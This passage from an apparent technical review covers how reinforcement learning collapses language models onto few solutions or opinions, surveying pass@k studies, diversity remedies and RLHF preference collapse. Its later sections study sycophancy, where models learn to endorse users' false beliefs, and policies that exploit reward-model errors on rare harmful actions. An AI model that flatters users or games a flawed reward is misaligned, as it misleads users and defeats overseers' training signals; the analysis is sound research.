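A policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. In Dymetman's example, an output has three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and it is correct if the first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible outputs are correct. The policy chooses the last token from the second alone. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when $\beta$ was 0.2, and on 000 alone when $\beta$ was 0.1. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not contribute to this result.

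Dymetman attributes this collapse mainly to the mismatch between the filtered model and what the policy can represent. The mismatch explains the loss of six correct outputs, but not the fall from the remaining three to one. To be fully accurate, this policy must always follow a given second token with the same last token, which also fixes the first token, so it can produce at most three different outputs. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions would score higher on the objective than 000 alone, because it would be just as accurate and closer to the base model, but gradient ascent did not find it.

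Dymetman reports a similar failure in a policy that can represent the filtered model exactly. With a weak penalty, the policy still collapsed when exact gradient ascent started from the base model. It collapsed much less when gradient ascent started from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty. Because the objective was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the training dynamics can cause a collapse that the objective does not favour, although only in a very small model.

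### An experiment to separate the accounts

The clearest test of whether the objective or the training dynamics suppress the less common route would use equal rewards, a KL penalty and a known reference policy. Suppose the reference policy takes the ramp in 60% of its successful runs and the side street in 40%. According to the exponential formula, the best policy keeps this split for every value of $\beta$. If training ends at 99/1 and stays there, the objective cannot be the cause. If the split drifts at first but returns to 60/40 with longer training, the dynamics only slow the policy's progress to the optimum.

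A second check would be to add a small, known difference in reward. If the ramp earns an extra 0.01, the optimal split is about 80/20 with a $\beta$ of 0.01 and about 71/29 with a $\beta$ of 0.02. If several optimisers reach these splits, the objective explains the result. If the final split changes with the optimiser, the starting point or the number of rollouts while the objective stays fixed, the training dynamics are at least partly responsible.

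Both causes can operate in the same training run, and their relative importance probably depends on the method. Lochab and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, as some recent RLVR methods do, so the formula does not apply. The objective values all correct answers equally, and the training dynamics therefore determine which ones the model favours. In RLHF, a reward model can give slightly different scores to answers that people consider equally good. With a weak KL penalty, those differences could produce a collapse even under perfect optimisation.

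### When a solution stops working

Collapsing to a single solution may do no harm while conditions stay the same. A robot that always takes the ramp delivers as reliably as one that uses all three routes, but it becomes less reliable if ice closes the ramp.

Lochab and colleagues prove that an even spread is the best protection against the worst such change. Suppose there are $m$ correct solutions, and a change in conditions disables up to $s$ of them, where $s$ is less than $m$. If the policy keeps its old probabilities, an even spread still succeeds with probability at least

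$$1 - \frac{s}{m}.$$

Any uneven split has a lower minimum, because its $s$ most common solutions together hold more than $s/m$ of the probability. The table compares an even split with one that gives the ramp 90%, the side street 9% and the lift 1%.

| Closed routes | Success with 90/9/1 | Success with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Lift | 99% | 66.7% |
| Side street | 91% | 66.7% |
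| Ramp | 10% | 66.7% |
| Ramp and side street | 1% | 33.3% |

The even split is better only when the ramp closes. If exactly one route closes and each is equally likely to close, both policies succeed 66.7% of the time on average. If the ramp is the least likely to close, the 90/9/1 policy succeeds more often on average. The theorem therefore supports an even spread for an operator who cares about the worst case or does not know which route will fail.

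The even split has a larger advantage if the robot can try again. Suppose the ramp is closed and the robot makes up to eight independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 57% with the 90/9/1 split and almost 100% with the even split. If the side street is closed too, the chances are 8% and 96%. A program that checks several candidate answers from a language model benefits from a more even split in the same way.

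A KL penalty would not necessarily prepare the model for a change in conditions, because it keeps the model close to the reference policy's mix of answers. If the reference policy splits 90/9/1 across three answers and all three earn equal reward, the optimal policy has the same split.

The theorem also assumes that the policy does not respond to the change. A robot that could detect a closed ramp could switch to another route, as long as training had not removed its ability to use it.

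The benefit of an even spread also depends on what counts as a different solution. Suppose the robot has ten correct plans, eight of which use the ramp at different speeds or times. An even spread over the plans puts 80% of the probability on the ramp, and one patch of ice there can make all eight fail. To protect against that, a developer has to group the plans into solution modes that fail for different reasons and spread the probability over those modes.

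## Evidence of lost solutions in language models, and the remedies

If training removes some of a language model's correct solutions, extra attempts at a problem should help the model less after training than before. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

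Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Do base models overtake trained ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the same prompts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9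 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On primary-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

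"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve in the case tested. Adding a weak KL penalty to RLVR did not preserve the base model's coverage, because it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

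Critics replied that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, and the trained model solved some puzzles that its base model failed at every attempt. Others questioned the scoring. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a second model judged its reasoning valid. The RLVR-trained model then stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at every $k$ they tested. This is hard to reconcile with the hand checks, but those covered few questions, and a model acting as judge also makes mistakes. A third reply, made in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is to use a curriculum that matches the difficulty of the problems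 to the model's progress.

Newer comparisons are mixed. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with versions of each trained by four reinforcement learning methods. Average pass@128 on five mathematics benchmarks was higher after training in 10 of the 12 cases. Both exceptions involved the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO lowered its average from 75.4% to 74.2%, and its score on the 2024 AIME from 66.7% to 46.7%, while a variant called DAPO raised the average to 80.3%. Part of the gain may come from the limit on answer length, which was the same as in training and could cut off a base model that writes longer answers. The base models might also catch up beyond 128 attempts.

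d'Aliberti and colleagues compared pass@32 on six mathematics benchmarks. After training with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's normalisation of advantages, it was below the base model's on four of them. The largest fall was from 87.5% to 76.7%. On that benchmark, a method called MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare, reached 85.0%.

As of late 2026, the crossover looks like a common effect of particular training methods, and there is good evidence against treating the base model's abilities as a fixed limit. Pass@k can't fully establish whether an ability is new, because a model that gives every possible answer some probability would eventually produce any solution. Longer training doesn't reliably help either. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with five common RLVR recipes, and accuracy eventually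 dropped abruptly under all five. They link the drop to the loss of distinct solution methods.

### Counting solution modes

Pass@k also doesn't detect when a model loses alternative solutions to a problem. A model that gives the same correct answer every time still gets a perfect score. To measure this loss, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. A program checks every answer and assigns the correct ones to solution modes.

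| Task | What the model must produce | Two correct answers are the same mode if they |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points, with no two linked points alike | use the same colours at the same points |
| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target from given numbers | differ only in the order of two added or multiplied terms |
| Python factors | A function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | return the same four divisors |
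| MathIR | Steps that solve a linear equation | pass through the same equations |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | use the same set of ingredients |

One Python problem uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93. 18 has four divisors other than 1 and itself, and the others have two each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Two functions with different code but the same outputs count as one, so no second model has to judge whether two answers differ.

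Simply counting the modes in a batch of answers would mix diversity with accuracy, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to count. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) avoids this by looking only at correct answers. It is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers in mode $c$.

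Suppose one delivery robot always succeeds and splits its runs 90/9/1 between the ramp, the side street and the lift. Its PCMD is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0081 + 0.0001) = 0.18. Another succeeds on only 20% of runs but splits those successes evenly among the three routes, so its PCMD is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. In eight runs, the first robot finds 1.61 different working routes on average and the second finds 1.27. The first robot finds more only because it succeeds five times as often.

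PCMD is undefined for a problem on which a model has fewer than two correct answers. Training may change which problems have a defined PCMD, which can distort a comparison of PCMD before and after training.

### What RLVR did on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three RLVR methods on each of the five tasks. Each task had 384 training problems and 128 test problems, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

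A further check controlled for the changing set of problems by counting only those with at least two correct answers both before and after training. It used 64 new answers per problem on two tasks, from three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD in all 30 runs. This is strong evidence that the training caused the loss, at least in small models on short, artificial problems.

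Measured diversity depends on what counts as a different solution, most of all in Python. If one function returns 2 for the number 18 and another returns 9, the benchmark counts two modes, though both answers come from the factorisation 2 × 9. Merging such pairs removed most or all of one remedy's advantage on the harder Python problems.

Frontier models also gave repetitive answers. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the first three difficulty levels, with a mean PCMD of 0.232, the same concentration as an even split over 1.3 modes. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570, but it solved only 27.3% of its problems. Even with 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of only 3.75 of about 222 modes on the easiest Python problems.

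The researchers had no version of each model from before reinforcement learning, so these figures do not show that it made frontier models repetitive. The models also differ in size, data and settings. Some of the concentration came from the prompt. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint from the harder MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly one more mode among every eight correct answers. Turning off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 in Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

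### Sampling differently

A user can get some variety without retraining by combining answers from different models, because they tend to settle on different answers. For all 21 pairs of frontier models, four answers from each model contained more modes on average than eight from one of them, but the gain was only 0.1 to 0.3 modes.

Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, is less dependable. With reasoning off, raising it from 0 to 2 increased the number of modes GPT-5.6 Sol found in eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15, but reduced its accuracy from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21% because most answers ran until they hit the length limit. In small models already trained with RLVR, none of the temperatures tested restored much diversity.

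### Changing the reward or the advantage

Two remedies give rarer correct answers more credit when the model samples them. IPS-GRPO, from Sinha and colleagues, divides an outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of rollouts. UCPO, from Lochab and colleagues, adds a penalty for an uneven split among correct answers. In practice, it leaves the total advantage of the correct answers unchanged but shifts some of it to those to which the model assigns lower probability.

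In the earlier group of eight robot runs, five took the ramp, two took the side street and one failed. The policy gives the ramp a probability of 60% and the side street 30%. The table shows each run's advantage before normalisation, with UCPO's penalty strength set to 0.5.

| Method | Each ramp run | Each side-street run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| IPS-GRPO | −0.4 | +2 | −2 |
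| UCPO | +0.111 | +0.160 | −0.875 |

IPS-GRPO gives a successful ramp run a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and a successful side-street run 1/(2/8) = 4. The group's mean reward is 2, so a ramp run is now penalised even though it succeeded. UCPO makes a much smaller change. The five ramp runs still get more total reinforcement than the two side-street runs, but by less than before.

Neither IPS-GRPO nor UCPO can directly reinforce a route that is missing from the group. If every successful run took the ramp, IPS-GRPO would multiply all their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel it. UCPO would leave their advantages unchanged. Both methods therefore have to start before the alternatives disappear.

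Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on Gemma-3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with puzzles whose valid solutions they could list in full. The table shows the share of those solutions that the trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Rebuild block structures from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Find logical formulas that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

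These are large gains, though each test set had at most 50 problems. The method adds little computation, but it needs a group large enough to estimate frequencies. On the causal puzzle, groups of four reached only 17.6%. Groups of 16 gave the best result. Larger groups were not consistently better, partly because a very rare outcome can get such a large reward that training becomes unstable.

In a second test, a model with about 5 million parameters designed drug molecules. IPS-GRPO raised the number of distinct molecules above a quality threshold from 5,695 to 7,371, and from 418 to 1,580 at a stricter threshold. IPS-GRPO has a drawback when rewards are graded, because it aims to make each solution's probability proportional to its reward. If one route earned 1 and another 0.5, the robot would take the worse one a third of the time.

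Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Training with UCPO took about the same resources as training with GRPO. At 64 attempts, UCPO led the best rival method by less than one point for each model, so its advantage over other ways of preserving diversity is much less certain than its advantage over GRPO. The largest gain over GRPO, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, was four problems out of 30. UCPO works on the probabilities of whole answers, so it may spread probability over several wordings of the same solution.

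### Changing the target

The exponential formula for the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues change that optimum with MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). It takes the most common answer whose reward exceeds a chosen threshold as an anchor, $z$, and gives every other answer above the threshold the reward

$$r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

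Substituting this into the formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely at the optimum. If the reference policy splits 90/9/1 between the three routes and $\beta$ is 0.01, the side street needs a bonus of only 0.023 and the lift 0.045. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity in both language and chemical models. MARA adds little computation because a KL penalty already requires the reference probabilities. The choice of threshold matters because MARA ignores differences in quality above it. MARA can reward only answers that the policy samples, so a mode that no longer appears gets no bonus.

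DPH-RL, from Li, Zhou and colleagues, replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with a divergence that punishes omissions, such as forward KL, which it computes on samples from the original model. In a policy with a separate logit for each answer, forward KL pushes answer $b$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(b) - \pi(b).$$

If the original model took the lift on 1% of runs and the current policy never does, the push is 0.01. The method can therefore bring back a lost mode, but only towards its original share, and only if the original model's samples include it. Li and colleagues report higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. They draw the original model's samples in advance, so they don't need to keep a reference model running throughout training.

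Changing the divergence may not be enough in a long training run. Huang and colleagues found that GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, one of the alternatives DPH-RL uses, also eventually collapsed. They proved that any fixed penalty of this kind fails if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the others is large enough relative to the penalty. The proof does not cover strategies with equal rewards.

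### Replaying what the model has already found

Re:Max, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, stores one successful example of each solution mode when a model first finds it, up to 16 per training problem. Each later update combines ordinary MaxRL training on new rollouts with training on the stored examples for one problem, all with equal weight.

With $k$ stored modes, the replay term pushes mode $b$ by an amount proportional to

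$$\frac{1}{k} - \pi(b).$$

If the robot has stored all three routes but now takes the ramp every time, the side street and the lift each get a push of 1/3 without having to appear in a new rollout first. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with a fixed store, no stored mode's probability can fall to zero. Modes that the model never found during training don't have this protection.

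The table shows how much replay added to MaxRL, averaged over the five tasks (for PCMD, over those with enough correct answers).

| Model | Change in pass@8 | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +30.7 points | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +13.3 points | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15.4 points | +0.088 |

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per task, replay greatly improved accuracy on three of four tasks. On the fourth, PantryPlan, it hardly changed accuracy and slightly reduced diversity.

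Replay adds little training time or memory. In the smallest model, adding it to Dr. GRPO lengthened training by about 1%, and the stored examples never took up more than about half a megabyte. Ordinary training still did worse than training with replay when given 50% more rollouts. Much of the benefit comes from remembering any success at all, since storing only the first solution to each problem achieved 58% of the gain in PCMD. Balancing several modes supplied the rest.

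Replay was not the best method on every task. On PantryPlan, GAPO, which like IPS-GRPO favours modes that are uncommon within a group, raised PCMD by 0.653. An ordinary KL penalty also did very well there, because the original model was already diverse. On MathIR, a penalty of the same strength cut pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% with replay. The ModeBench experiments also tested UCPO, which had lower average accuracy and diversity than replay. They did not test IPS-GRPO, MARA or DPH-RL, so the five remedies cannot all be ranked against each other.

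Replay also needs a program that can distinguish between solutions. Standard mathematics benchmarks check only the final number, so every correct derivation counts as the same mode. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on four of these benchmarks.

A developer needs an outside source of ideas to find a solution method that neither the original model nor the training run has produced. Huang and colleagues have a second model write short descriptions of different solution methods for each training problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each one. An extra term in the objective stops any one method from dominating. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 points over strong baselines in Qwen models and by up to 11.5 points in Phi models. The second model is needed only to prepare the training data.

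### Is one correct answer enough?

Pass@1 is the right measure when the user takes a single answer, any correct answer is as good as another, and conditions in use match those in training. Someone who asks for the sum of the primes below 20, for example, has no use for a second derivation. In such cases, a remedy that lowers pass@1, as UCPO did for the smallest model, makes the system worse. Extra modes can also be harmful if the checker misses something. For example, a route may pass a test for arriving on time but still be dangerous to pedestrians.

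The argument fails when the user wants several options to choose from, as with snacks or candidate drugs. It also fails on hard problems where a program can check many attempts with little compute, because repeating one failed approach 100 times is a waste.

The evidence is less clear when conditions change. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected four correct answers per problem, then withdrew one option, such as an ingredient or a colour. The chance that at least one answer still worked was higher with Re:Max than with MaxRL by 11 points in graph colouring, 7 in PantryPlan and 6 in Python. The two methods were almost equal in Countdown and MathIR, and when two options were withdrawn, Re:Max did 5 points worse in Countdown. The test checks old answers against a changed problem, but a capable model that learns of the change can often solve the problem again. Re:Max therefore helps most when nobody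 tells the model about the change or there is no time to ask it again.

A model can also fail to learn a skill because an easier one always worked. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs with both short and long valid routes. One method they used was self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a correct answer. The self-distilled model did well on a single attempt at ordinary graphs and had the best single-attempt score on larger ones, but it relied on the easy routes. When the researchers cut links so that fewer routes worked, it solved none of the problems, while models that had learned more varied routes could solve some.

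## Rewards learned from people

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's comparisons, so a minority's preferences can disappear at two points. The reward model may score them wrongly, or optimisation may drop those preferences even when the scores are right.

### From votes to near-certainty

Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually turn such a proportion into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

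$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

where the left side is the probability that a rater prefers A, and $r$ is the score. The gap between the two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds, $\log(51/49) = 0.04$. A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.2. The gap reflects how consistently raters choose A, not how much they care. Nine raters in ten with a mild preference for short answers produce the same gap as nine in ten who can't stand long ones.

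Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the 51/49 split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show that optimisation can erase a minority preference even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always answers A, although 49% of raters prefer B, because every B answer slightly lowers the average reward. They call this near-total disregard of minority preferences "preference collapse". Close votes are common. They cite earlier projects in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with the researchers on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

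A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ makes the result less extreme. Under the exponential formula for the optimum, the optimal policy's odds on A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{0.04/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the reference policy is evenly split, the factor is about 55 and the optimal policy answers A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often it answers A for other values.

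| $\beta$ | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 14.2% | 93.1% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 99.8% |

Only one cell in the table matches the raters' split. A weak KL penalty exaggerates the majority preference, while a strong one preserves the reference policy's existing skew. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove this bias.

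They also found that, given two random answers to a prompt, the reference versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B usually gave one nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may explain this, because an answer's probability is a product with one factor per token, so longer answers tend to be far less probable. But an opinion can be worded in many ways, so a lopsided ratio between two texts doesn't show that the model seldom expresses one of the opinions.

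### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which aims for a policy that gives each answer the probability implied by its score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

They looked for a term $R(\pi)$ that, added to the reward, would make this policy the optimum. The requirement leads to a differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

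whose solution is $-\log \pi$ plus terms that do not affect the optimum. This is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. The objective then equals a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it is highest when the two are the same, and a 51/49 vote gives 51/49 answers. Developers who use entropy bonuses normally tune the weight for performance, but here any other weight would sharpen or flatten the raters' split.

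The plain method failed on language because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over them. Text from OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

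The measure of success was the divergence between the policy's and the reward model's splits over pairs of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The table compares ordinary RLHF with the best setting of the modified method.

| Model | $\beta$ | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
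| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The published range of improvement, 29% to 41%, combines Llama at a $\beta$ of 1 with OPT at 0.1. The two tests differ in difficulty because the experiments divided the learned scores by $\beta$. At 0.1, a perfect result would mean turning a 51/49 vote into 60/40. Preference matching also made Llama's answers more than twice as long at a $\beta$ of 1 and slightly lowered their entropy, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. These are early results on small models, and all of them leave a large mismatch.

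### When the majority should win

It is often wrong to train a model to give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. Xiao and colleagues want this only for questions with no single correct answer. If a tenth of raters prefer an answer with an arithmetic mistake, the model should not make that mistake a tenth of the time. If 2% of raters prefer an answer that helps with a burglary, the model should not help with 2% of such requests.

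Following the majority can be right even on matters of taste. If nine in ten users want short answers and the model can't tell who is asking, always answering briefly satisfies the most people, just as always recommending romance best matched the 70/30 viewer's choices. A developer who aims to satisfy the most people therefore wants this "collapse".

This argument is weaker when someone uses the model to find out what people want. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If a fifth of its customers want the vegan dish, it may be worth adding to a long menu, but the chain would never learn this from a model that always recommends meat.

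It also matters whether the same people keep losing. If the same 49% lose each of a thousand votes, they never get their way, whereas everyone gets their way about half the time if a different 49% lose each vote. The reward model's scores look identical in both cases.

### Which traits grow

The 51/49 example concerns two answers, but people usually worry about traits that many answers share, such as brevity or flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule. Let $g(y)$ measure how much of a trait answer $y$ has. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the average amount of the trait changes by

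$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

The trait grows if it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting policy's answers. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by $\beta$. The trait can therefore grow even if the raters don't want it, as long as it accompanies something they reward.

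Their example is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model does this on 20% of prompts, and endorsements score 1.2 while corrections score 1.0. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy endorses the false belief 65% of the time. If the starting rate were 1%, the optimal policy would endorse it only 7% of the time. The shift is therefore much smaller when the starting model already gives corrections a high probability.

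Whether endorsements score higher than corrections on average depends on how strongly raters prefer one to the other, as well as how often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two average scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, averaged over all pairs of one endorsement and one correction. A few pairs on which raters nearly all agree can therefore outweigh many on which they are closely split.

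| Kind of endorsement | Share of endorsements | Raters who prefer it to a correction | Score relative to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful | 90% | 60% | +0.41 |
| Grovelling | 10% | 2% | −3.89 |

Raters prefer the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but its average score is 0.02 lower than a correction's. Shapira and colleagues prove that endorsements can have a lower average score even when they win nearly every comparison. Near-unanimous dislike of rare answers can therefore protect against sycophancy when optimisation is weak.

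Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower $\beta$, removes the protection. If the starting policy splits evenly between endorsing and correcting, the optimal policy endorses 57% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.1. The stronger optimisation drops the grovelling answers but keeps the tactful ones, which score higher than corrections.

Strong optimisation can also make rare answers common, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, however rare, provided the starting policy can produce them. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. If the starting policy produces endorsements and corrections equally often, endorsements rise to 58% of answers at a $\beta$ of 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, they fall to 26% because the corrections that score 3 make up most answers.

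Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give sycophantic answers higher scores than corrections. They used factual questions accompanied by a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest, as the rule predicts. One weakness is that the two sets of answers were generated with different instructions, so the agreeing answers may have scored higher partly because of an encouraging style.

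The rule also gives the smallest correction that stops the increase, a penalty on endorsements. In the 20% example, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the difference in score. Using it requires detecting endorsements reliably during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model with it.

### Errors on cases that raters seldom see

So far the scores have represented the raters' preferences correctly, but a reward model will be less reliable on answers that raters rarely compared. Optimisation can then turn its errors on those answers into the trained model's normal behaviour.

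Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explains when a reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. This can happen whenever some policy has high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best policy, and the reward model's training data contain few examples of what that policy does. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's actions, which it scores highest. Those actions are rare in the data, so the average error stays small even though the bad policy is optimal under this reward model.

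Suppose people rate the delivery robot's runs from 0 to 1, and one rated run in 10,000 cuts through a playground. Those runs should score 0, but the reward model gives them 1. It scores all other runs correctly, and the best of them gets 0.9. The model's average error is only 0.0001, but a robot trained to maximise the model's score will still cut through the playground every time.

This is worse than the failures on rare inputs in earlier sections. A classifier that fails on one photograph in 10,000 keeps that error rate as long as the mix of photographs stays the same. A policy chooses its own actions, so it can make the rare case happen every time.

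A KL penalty gives only limited protection. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, all other answers score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the harmful answer scores 1.84, the optimal policy gives it 99% of the time. That score corresponds to a prediction that 86% of raters would prefer the harmful answer to another. The prediction may be badly wrong, but only about two comparisons in a million would reveal the error. Lukas gives a version of the theorem for RLHF that applies when every prompt has at least one bad answer with a low enough probability under the reference policy. This condition is plausible for language models because a harmful answer can be written in a great many ways. Lukas gives the example of replacing every space with a cat emoji.

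More accurate reward models solve the problem in principle, because a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the training data include every possible case. But the permitted error shrinks with the frequency of the rarest case, and soon becomes too small to achieve. The theorems also describe the worst case, so they show that a disastrous reward model can pass the usual accuracy test but don't show how often training produces one.

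Reward models can make errors on unusual formats. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose features that a reward model might wrongly favour, and tested each by adding it to answers or removing it. Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a standard benchmark for reward models, often scored text higher when it had three spaces between words. In one batch of political questions, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 on average, while a language model acting as judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test whether such text was rare in the reward model's training data, so the cause is unknown.

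### Demographic drift in generated images

Reward models for image generators are supposed to score a picture's quality and how well it fits its prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested whether raising these scores also changes who appears in the picture.

The researchers used three image generators that turn random noise into a picture in one step. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the generator. Before and after the adjustment, a classifier compared each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with a score that rewards fine detail and was not trained on any data.

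The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as White after optimisation.

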